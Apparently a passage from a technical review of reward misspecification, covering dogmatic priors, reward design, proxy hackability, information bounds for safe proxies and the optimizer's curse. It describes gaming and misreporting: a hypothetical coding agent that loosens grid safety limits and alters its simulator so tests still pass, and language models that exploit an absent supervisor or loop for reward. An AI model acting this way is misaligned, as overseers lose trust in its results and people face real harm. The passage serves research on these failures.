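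Using the designer's beliefs doesn't fully remove the difficulty, since an overconfident designer will judge a dangerous agent favourably. If the designer's competence is in doubt, an inspector also has to judge the designer's prior and, by the same argument, needs another source of probabilities. Marklund and colleagues leave room for this when they mention a third party.

### What an agent's own prior can guarantee

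Leike and Hutter show how badly an agent can do while remaining optimal by its own prior. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives each a positive prior probability, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Environments with shorter descriptions get more weight, so the prior depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, roughly the programming language used to describe them. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists have used it as a standard of ideal behaviour.

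For prediction alone, the choice of language matters little: a change of language alters the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that nothing similar holds for an agent that acts. They take any policy $\pi$ that a program can compute, however foolish, and construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Let $\xi$ be the average over all environments under an ordinary prior, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure from it. Then they mix the two:

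$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, about 99 per cent of the weight is on $\nu$. An agent that departs from $\pi$ expects no reward in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected reward is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or just under 0.01. Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 from it. Experience won't correct the mistake, because the two environments produce the same observations as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and so the probability of $\nu$ never falls. The agent would have to depart from $\pi$ to find out that it can still receive reward after doing so.

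In one example, an agent receives 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of one third per bit, while random guessing earns one half. AIXI still follows the poor policy if it has a dogmatic prior built around that policy. An agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception, because no threat about the future can deter it.

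The dogmatic agent's poor score need not be lower than it expects. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, so it learns to forecast its poor score accurately. In the terms of the robot example, its belief error goes to zero on the actions it takes, and its false beliefs concern actions it never tries. Checking an agent's forecasts against its results would therefore not reveal the fault.

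Measures of intelligence also depend on a prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to score a policy by the reward it would earn across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a policy has the maximum score exactly when it is optimal under that prior. An AIXI that uses the same prior as the measure therefore gets the maximum score. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a different prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They get the same result for a fixed AIXI by changing the measure's prior to put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. For some prior, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

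A standard that doesn't weight environments is no better. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But for any two different policies, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second when their actions first differ. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

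These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind them unnatural, but the priors are hard to rule out. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. The dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the reference machine when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The program the reference machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one grows with the complexity of the policy, so it is short for simple dogmas such as "do nothing". Someone must also still choose the reference machine.

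In the LessWrong discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a commenter objects that a prior which was really one's own would not favour any universe so strongly as to prevent reasonable exploration. An agent with a good prior explores as much as it should without being forced to, and a period of forced exploration may not help enough if the prior is bad, since some harmful beliefs can survive it and cause a disaster later. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorem discredits Bayesian reasoning. But one has to judge a prior from outside the agent, as Marklund and colleagues recommend. A designer could also accidentally install a dogma, for instance by warning a system that every unfamiliar action is probably disastrous.

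Leike and Hutter (2017) consider forced exploration as a partial remedy. An agent called BayesExp adds it to Bayesian planning, and the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable future reward goes to zero whatever the universal prior. Leike and Hutter call this property, *weak asymptotic optimality*, the only known nontrivial objective notion of optimality for such general learners. However, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward, and an agent can satisfy the criterion by falling into a trap where little reward is available.

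### An agent that expects more than it receives

The dogmatic agent forecasts its own score well, but an agent that is wrong about the actions it does take will score lower than it expects, and others may gain from its error. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, 2026) simulate a principal who pays an agent to do a task. The payment depends on how the state of the environment changes. The agent bears the cost of its actions and chooses them using its own, possibly wrong, model of their effects. The principal knows the true probabilities of those effects and, in this part of the study, the agent's model. The simulated task has five states, three actions and three steps, and the results are averages over 20 trials with random rewards and costs.

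When the agent's model differs from the principal's, the agent expects a higher return than it gets. The principal promises larger payments than when both use the true model, but actually pays less and ends up better off. This happens because the principal sets the contract to minimise the payment expected under the true probabilities, while keeping the desired action best under the agent's probabilities. The cheapest way to do this is to attach the payments to outcomes that the agent thinks are more likely than they are.

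Suppose an agent can either take one action, which costs it 0.4, or do nothing, which costs and pays nothing. The action leads to outcome X with probability 0.2 and to Y with probability 0.8, but the agent thinks the two are equally likely. If both sides knew the true probabilities, the principal could promise 0.5 for Y and would pay 0.4 on average. With the mistaken agent, the principal promises 0.8 for X instead. The agent expects to receive 0.4, just enough to cover its cost, but it actually receives 0.16 on average, for an average loss of 0.24.

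The study is small, and its principal knows far more than most designers, but it shows that a gap between expected and realised performance doesn't have to hurt the person who set the task. The principal profits when the agent does worse than it expected, so the principal has no reason to correct the agent's expectation. The designer of a cleaning robot does have a reason, because the robot's mistaken belief leads it to ruin the designer's floors.

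Yılmaz and colleagues also consider a principal who has to learn the agent's model. The principal can learn it only from the agent's choices, because the state changes follow the true probabilities whatever the agent believes. With three steps in each of 200 rounds, the principal's estimate converged on the agent's model if that model was among the candidates. With one step per round, it sometimes settled on the wrong model, because the agent rarely or never visited some situations where the candidate models would have led to different choices. Designers who try to infer what a system believes from its behaviour are likely to meet the same problem.

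### When the best objective to install is not one's own

If the designer and the agent can have different probabilities, they can also have different objectives, and the designer may want it that way. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from the analogy with animals. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but an animal's rewards come from things like food and water. They asked which reward function would make a given agent do best by a separate measure of fitness. In this section's notation, with $r^*$ for the designer's objective, the *optimal reward problem* is to find

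$$\hat{r}_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\max_{\hat{r} \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{e} p(e)\, E\big[\, r^*(h) \mid A(\hat{r}),\, e \,\big].$$

Here $A(\hat{r})$ is the agent when its reward function is $\hat{r}$, $h$ is the history it produces in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration. The probabilities $p(e)$ are the designer's. The formula resembles the one for bounded optimality, except that the designer can change only the reward and not the rest of the program. If $\mathcal{R}$ includes $r^*$, the designer can expect the best choice to do at least as well as $r^*$ itself. Another reward can do better than $r^*$ only because the agent is limited and can't maximise $r^*$ perfectly.

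In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, a learning agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The fitness measure doesn't include thirst, yet the best reward functions found in the search penalised thirst as well as hunger. Agents with these rewards achieved higher fitness than agents rewarded with fitness itself. A penalty for thirst lets the agent learn directly that water matters, instead of having to work it out from meals it failed to eat.

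Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). As *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) summarises it, an agent with limited reasoning will perform worse than it could if it tries to optimise the task's own reward, so the designer looks for another reward that lets it learn the task. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) automates this search by evolving reward functions, and reports experiments in which the evolved functions outperformed the task's natural reward.

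Adding to a reward is risky, though, because the agent may pursue the addition for its own sake. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form of addition. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

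to its reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem is that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path, discounting as usual. Each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ gained on arriving in a state cancels the $\Phi(s')$ lost on leaving it, and all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. (This requires the potential to be zero wherever the task ends, or to fade away through discounting.) Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition that depends only on the transition is safe in every environment.

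An invented example shows how this affects a limited agent. A robot stands in a corridor, with a prize worth 1 one step to its left and a prize worth 10 five steps to its right. Taking either prize ends the task, and there is no discounting. Before every move, the robot looks a fixed number of steps ahead and makes the first move of the best plan it finds, preferring the shorter plan if two are equal. The table gives the intended value the robot collects under each of three rewards.

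| Reward | Looks 2 steps ahead | Looks 3 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| the prizes only | 1 | 1 |
| the prizes, plus 2 for every step right | 10 | 0 |
| the prizes, plus a potential that rises by 2 per cell to the right | 10 | 10 |

With the designer's own objective, the robot doesn't look far enough ahead to find the large prize, so it takes the small one. Adding a reward of 2 for every step right solves this for a robot that looks two steps ahead. But when a robot that looks three steps ahead reaches the last cell before the prize, finishing immediately is worth 12, while going back one cell, returning and then finishing is worth 14. It steps back and returns, then chooses the same plan again, so it never finishes. The potential prevents this by subtracting 2 for each step back.

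The theorem is narrower than the table may suggest. It covers only optimal policies, and neither robot can compute one. A potential that rose towards the small prize would leave the optimal policy unchanged but still lead a short-sighted robot the wrong way. Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), point out that a limited agent in a complex task may never learn an optimal policy, so designers may want to consider changes to the reward that alter which policy is optimal. In their method, the agent learns from the sum of the task's reward and an added *intrinsic* reward. As the agent learns, the method adjusts the intrinsic reward so that the resulting policy earns more of the task's reward.

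A designer can revise the reward as the learner improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives a worked example in which the learner begins by choosing at random among all its actions. The first reward function penalises only the worst action and gives every other action the maximum reward. Once the learner has stopped choosing the worst action, the next function penalises the second worst too, and so on. The first function describes the designer's goal poorly, since it rewards the second-worst action as much as the best, but it works at that stage because it suits the learner's current behaviour.

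### A proxy chosen on purpose

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) studied the usual practice, in which an expert tries a reward function, watches the agent train and adjusts the numbers. Its computational experiments confirmed that a reward function can be *overfit* to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well there and worse with others. When experts were observed designing rewards, they overfit them in the same way. They also tended to judge how good each action was in each state, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. The corridor robot's reward for each step right has both faults. Moving right is good in every cell, but the robot can collect more reward by going back and repeating the step, and it does this only when given one more step of foresight.

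A proxy can differ from the intended objective by choice or by mistake. The experimenters who penalised thirst could measure their intended objective separately, and they kept the penalty because it improved that measure. The vacuum cleaner's designer rewarded the machine for collecting dirt without noticing that it could dump the dirt and collect it again. The cases differ in whether the designer has tested the resulting behaviour against something other than the proxy, using the agent that will be deployed, in the conditions it will face. Comparing the proxy with the intended objective can't distinguish the two cases, because it shows a difference in both.

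That test covers only a particular agent, so a deliberate proxy can become a mistaken one without any change to the reward. An engineer who installed a better planner in the corridor robot could reasonably expect an improvement, but the intended value would fall from 10 to 0. Optimal reward methods therefore require a new search, or at least a new test, whenever the learner changes.

Designers who search for a reward also need a way to measure $r^*$. Singh, Lewis and Barto could count the steps on which their agent was not hungry. People who use proxies because they can't state or measure what they want have no such count, and if they search using a second proxy, they will find the best reward for that proxy. Choosing a reward deliberately helps when an agent is bad at pursuing a known objective, but it doesn't supply the objective.

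## What follows when a fixed proxy is maximised

When an agent has accurate beliefs and its designer judges it by its average result, only proxy error remains. The vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt was in this position, and could at worst leave a floor dirty. Researchers have tried to work out how much the loss can grow as an agent gets better at maximising a proxy that nobody corrects.

### Hackable objectives

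Skalse and colleagues start with whether a proxy could ever mislead. They call a proxy and an intended objective *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the two objectives rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If $J_{\hat r}$ and $J_{r^*}$ are a policy's average scores on the proxy and the intended objective, the set must contain policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) < J_{\hat r}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{r^*}(\pi) > J_{r^*}(\pi').$$

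Maximising a fixed proxy can do harm if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy score but lowers the intended value. If there is no such pair, no improvement on the proxy can lower the intended value, whatever route training takes.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot picks a set of rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth twice as much to the owner.

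The first of these proxies also fails if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house with probability 0.45 and otherwise does nothing. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.35 on the intended objective. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so it ranks higher on the proxy but lower on the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two objectives are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average score is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two objectives weight those frequencies in different proportions, they will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does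 not avoid the problem.

Hackability does not measure harm, though, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however close the two are in value and however unlikely training is to reach them. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-built proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues' conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" therefore goes further than their theorem. Almost every proxy is hackable, including many that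 work well, so designers cannot use hackability to pick out the dangerous ones.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where a person's utility depends on $L$ attributes of the world but the agent's reward depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising this incomplete proxy indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Skalse and colleagues describe the model's assumptions as decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost.

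In a made-up example with both features, a town divides 10 units of water between its farms and its river. If the farms get $a$ and the river gets $b$, the town values the result at $\ln a + \ln b$, but the agent in charge of the water gets a reward of only $\ln a$.

| Farms | River | Proxy | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | -0.01 |
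| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | -2.30 |

At first, moving water to the farms helps the town and raises the proxy. After 5 units, moving more hurts the town, and the last step in the table leaves the town 2.29 worse off while raising the proxy by about 0.01. Leaving the river out of the proxy would be harmless if the farms and the river did not share the water. The agent takes the river's water because it can still raise the score slightly, even though draining the river is not one of its objectives.

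The loss is unlimited only because the town's utility has no floor. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer summarised the theorem as roughly saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. If a dry river lowered the town's utility by only 5 points, the agent would still drain it, but the loss would stop there. The NeurIPS meta-review recorded doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings, and a complaint that the conditions were not very transparent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome improves if the reward can refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can update the proxy over time. A town that reviewed the agent's instructions after every unit of water could stop near 5.

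A proxy can also fail by rewarding too many things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a means. In the paper, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1,000 once every 100,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. If the proxy gives 50 for each step spent at the means, the agent will stay there and never reach the goal, even though the proxy's reward for reaching the goal is twenty times as large.

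### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much detail a proxy needs to be safe. Neither hackability nor the omitted-attributes model provides such a limit. The theorem covers *consequentialist* objectives, which score the outcome but not how the agent produced it. It does not cover objectives that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. It assumes that intended values lie between -1 and 1, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent gains its perfect knowledge of the environment.

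Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference values. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the highest average intended value that someone can achieve by choosing a policy with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the highest that a fully competent agent can achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, such as a reward model with random weights. A robot able to rearrange the world to suit a random function of its camera images would probably leave little that anyone values. The analysis is meant for settings where $\bar V$ is near zero and $V_0$ is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

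One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the company keeps the grid it already has. Suppose instead that it maximises a score that rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent can raise its score by loosening the safety limits that trigger them and then altering the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely. Raising the score this way takes considerable competence, and an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

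The theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must carry about the intended objective if maximising it is to reach the threshold on average:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the proxy conveys about $r^*$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the intended value when an agent maximises an unrelated objective. The probability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments and then maximised over outcomes. The last factor is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. For $a$ and $b$ it equals $a \log_2(a/b) + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$.

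Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the agent can attain only the outcomes in one of them. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which group that is. Because the agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, the designer has to make safe outcomes score highest in most of the groups, even though only one will turn out to matter. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify the safe outcomes in another, so the designer needs separate information about each group.

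Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, so that an unrelated objective scores 0.01, and the threshold is 0.5. The cost per group is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

With a million groups, $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, and the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits of information about the intended objective. In the general theorem, the same figures apply whenever $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ equals 0.01.

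This is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Getting it from people is harder, because a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices. A proxy can also contain far more information than this minimum and still be unsafe. Making good outcomes rarer raises the minimum slowly. Lowering the term from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it from 2.33 to 5.64 bits per group. Attainability matters much more. At one in a trillion, 2.33 bits per group add up to about 290 gigabytes.

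For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to provide for millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem, however, concerns the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare. This may be true if an outcome is a complete record of future data, since nearly all possible records are noise. But a short rule could exclude noise, and the theorem does not allow for such rules.

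### Independence, knowledge and revision

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that knows one blackout is bad can infer nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which divides the outcomes into known groups of similar outcomes, called *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the chance of attaining a cell.

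They argue that this need not help much, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In a deterministic environment where the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome, so the bound stays at 2.33 million bits. The reply depends heavily on this all-or-nothing assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 0.63, and the multiplier falls from a million to about 1.6. Real cases are probably somewhere between the two. Values are also unlikely to be independent between cells, since a general principle such as "people should have electricity" applies to very many cells. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

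Catastrophe in this model comes from competence, so assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly makes it as dangerous as possible. A further theorem concerns a weaker optimiser, which starts by choosing with equal probability among the policies that look best without any information. Optimisation then multiplies each policy's probability by $e^{\lambda f}$, where $f$ is the policy's average proxy score and $\lambda$ is the *optimisation pressure*, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If there is some chance that these policies differ in intended value, then for any limit on information, however tight, some proxy and some positive pressure do better on average than $V_0$.

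A simple example reproduces the usual pattern. A designer has 1,000 policies and cannot tell them apart in advance. Five hundred score 0 on both the proxy and the intended objective, and 499 score 1 on both. The remaining policy exploits a loophole and scores 3 on the proxy but -20 on the intended objective.

| Pressure $\lambda$ | Average proxy score | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
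| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.07 | -0.95 |
| 3 | 1.84 | -8.16 |
| unlimited | 3 | -20 |

A little pressure favours the good policies, which are numerous. More pressure favours the loophole, although the optimiser still chooses it less than 9 per cent of the time when $\lambda$ is 2. The proxy score rises throughout, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop. They cannot use the theorem either, because it establishes that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not how to find them or how large the gain is. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. Both methods limit what the agent can achieve, and Marklund and colleagues also interpret them as limits on what it learns about its environment.

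The most important assumption may be that the designer never revises the proxy. In the simplified case, the designer has to supply information about a million groups only because nobody yet knows which one is attainable. If the agent could find this out and then ask, the designer would need to supply information about only one group, and the minimum would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues expect continued learning to help because designers could give feedback as they watched the agent act, answer its questions about uncertain outcomes, and leave evidence of their wishes in the environment. They do not prove when this would prevent a catastrophe. An agent that treats its proxy as final would also have no reason to ask before acting.

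### Catastrophe, regret and reward-model error

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund and colleagues replace both reference values. They had first tried to define catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, but this depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. The new *baseline value* $V^\emptyset$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^\perp$ is the expected return of a sequence of states that is independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program describes. For $\eta$ between 0 and 1, a performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

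$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

The definition makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. It usually should be, because people have already shaped the world to suit themselves. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with the building game Minecraft. A program that filled every cell of the map at random would erase a player's city, but would be very unlikely to build the player's idea of the worst possible city, in which every structure resembles a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline and far above the worst case. This argument is informal, and the choice of programming language could matter in contrived cases.

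Comparing an agent's score with the baseline shows whether the agent does better or worse than no agent. *Regret*, the shortfall from the best available policy, does not show this. In one example, the state moves around a 48 by 48 grid, the baseline is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0, and no policy can score more than 10. An agent that scores 6 has a regret of at most 4, but it is worse than no agent and has lost about 23 per cent of the value between the baseline and the orthogonal value. If the baseline were 1, the same score and regret would be a large improvement. The orthogonal value also provides a scale, which a comparison with a single reference policy lacks.

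Regret still helps show whether a learned proxy is good enough to optimise. Fluri, Lang and colleagues state their result in the title of their 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Marklund and colleagues note that the paper uses *normalised* regret, which divides the shortfall by the difference between the best and worst policies, so 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst.

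A reward model with a small average error can still lead to high regret when it is maximised. Suppose the model is exactly right about every answer except one type, which it scores at 10 although its true value is 0. All other answers are worth between 0 and 1. If the faulty type makes up one in 100,000 of the training examples, the average error is 0.0001. An optimiser that can choose any answer will always choose this type, so its normalised regret is 1. The same failure can occur with an even smaller average error if the faulty type is rarer. Training error weights each mistake by how often it appears in the data, but optimisation changes how often each type of answer appears. Unlike the disappointment that comes from choosing among noisy estimates, this failure requires only a single fixed mistake.

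### Tests with language models

In the examples so far, the intended value is known by construction. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) arranged something similar for language models by converting the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments that Leike and colleagues built in 2017, into text. In five of them, the *observed reward* that the environment gives the agent differs from a *hidden reward* that represents what the designer wants. In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that the observed reward penalises only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always penalises crossing it. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the designer wants it to complete laps.

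The experimenters first tested four language models released in 2025 without further training. In Absent Supervisor, all four took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. These results are weak evidence about proxy maximisation, because the prompts gave the models the grid and the available moves but not the objective or the reward rule. When the experimenters told one model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from -9.1 to 22.0. A high hidden score could also be accidental. Another model mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect, and so did well in a test of whether it would accept being shut down.

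The training experiments are closer to the theory. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the observed reward. The table gives approximate scores for the two largest models.

| Environment and model | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | -50 | -56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | -63 | -63 | 40 | 25 |
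| Boat Race, 7 billion | -24 | -23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | -35 | -29 | 22 | 0 |

The first row covers two of three runs because the other stalled, and budget limits ended the largest model's runs before they fully converged. In every row, training left the observed reward well above the hidden reward. Hidden performance still rose by between 23 and 88 points, although Çağatan and Zhao, who report these figures, say that training fails to improve it and can make it worse. The models performed so badly before training that learning to pursue the proxy also helped with the intended task. This resembles the early part of the pressure table, but the experiments do not show a later collapse.

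Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, saying the models quickly find a rewarded strategy and never discover the safe one. They tried crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer record of their own moves and rewarding more varied output. None of these removed the failures. In Boat Race, exploration may not be the main problem. The trained models moved back and forth over one arrow tile for an observed reward of about 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model not trained on the task, completed laps and averaged 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden one. Switching to laps would raise a trained model's observed reward by about 2 points, so training would only weakly favour the switch even if the model explored thoroughly.

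## Why the option with the best estimate disappoints

The proxies in the previous section had definite faults, such as a loophole or a river left out of the objective. An agent can fall short of its forecast even when its estimates have no systematic fault. If it estimates the value of many options, with errors that average zero, and picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler studied this effect in decision analysis and proposed a remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

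In the simplest example, an analyst compares three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses that option and trusts its estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

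The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the analyst picks the best option more often. Smith and Winkler (2007) later published a correction because a simulation error had made the disappointment in this case look smaller than it is. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best of three options 73 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, not 0.22 as the original paper reported.

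### The proof, and a hundred options

Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$, $x_i$ for the error and $u_i = v_i + x_i$ for the estimate. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is really best. Then

$$v_k - u_k \;\le\; v_m - u_m,$$

because $v_k$ is at most $v_m$ and $u_k$ is at least $u_m$. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimate of $m$ is unbiased and which option is really best doesn't depend on the errors. The left-hand side, the surprise after the choice, therefore averages zero or less. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that gives this short proof, adds that the average is exactly zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option. The errors do not have to be normal or independent.

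Suppose 100 options have true values and errors that are all independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimates then have variance 2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. The true value of the option with that estimate averages only 1.77.

Bayes' rule explains why exactly half of the estimate is lost. The probability density of the true value, given the estimate, is proportional to the prior density times the density of the error that would be needed:

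$$p(v \mid u) \;\propto\; e^{-v^2/2}\, e^{-(u-v)^2/2} \;\propto\; e^{-(v-u/2)^2}.$$

This is a normal distribution with mean $u/2$. The other 99 estimates do not alter it, because they contain no information about this option. In general the expected true value is the estimate multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(v)}{\text{Var}(v)+\text{Var}(x)},$$

when both means are zero. The noisier the estimates, the more of the winning score is error.

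Choosing by estimate was still worthwhile. On average, an option picked at random would be worth 0 and the best of the hundred 2.51, so the agent got about 70 per cent of what was available. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, likewise says that the optimiser isn't making bad decisions, even though a naive estimate of what they will yield is too high. It also describes decision trees where the analyst picks the better-looking option at each of many branches, so averaging the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree.

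### Ranking options by posterior means

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. The agent calculates the *posterior mean* $m_i = E[v_i \mid u]$, its expectation of each true value given all the estimates, and picks the option with the highest one. If the agent's probabilities are correct, then

$$E[v_k - m_k] \;=\; E\big[\,E[v_k \mid u] - m_k\,\big] \;=\; E[m_k - m_k] \;=\; 0.$$

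The estimates determine the choice $k$, and the average true value of that option given those estimates is $m_k$ by definition. In the example, the agent halves every estimate, forecasts 1.77 for its choice and receives 1.77 on average.

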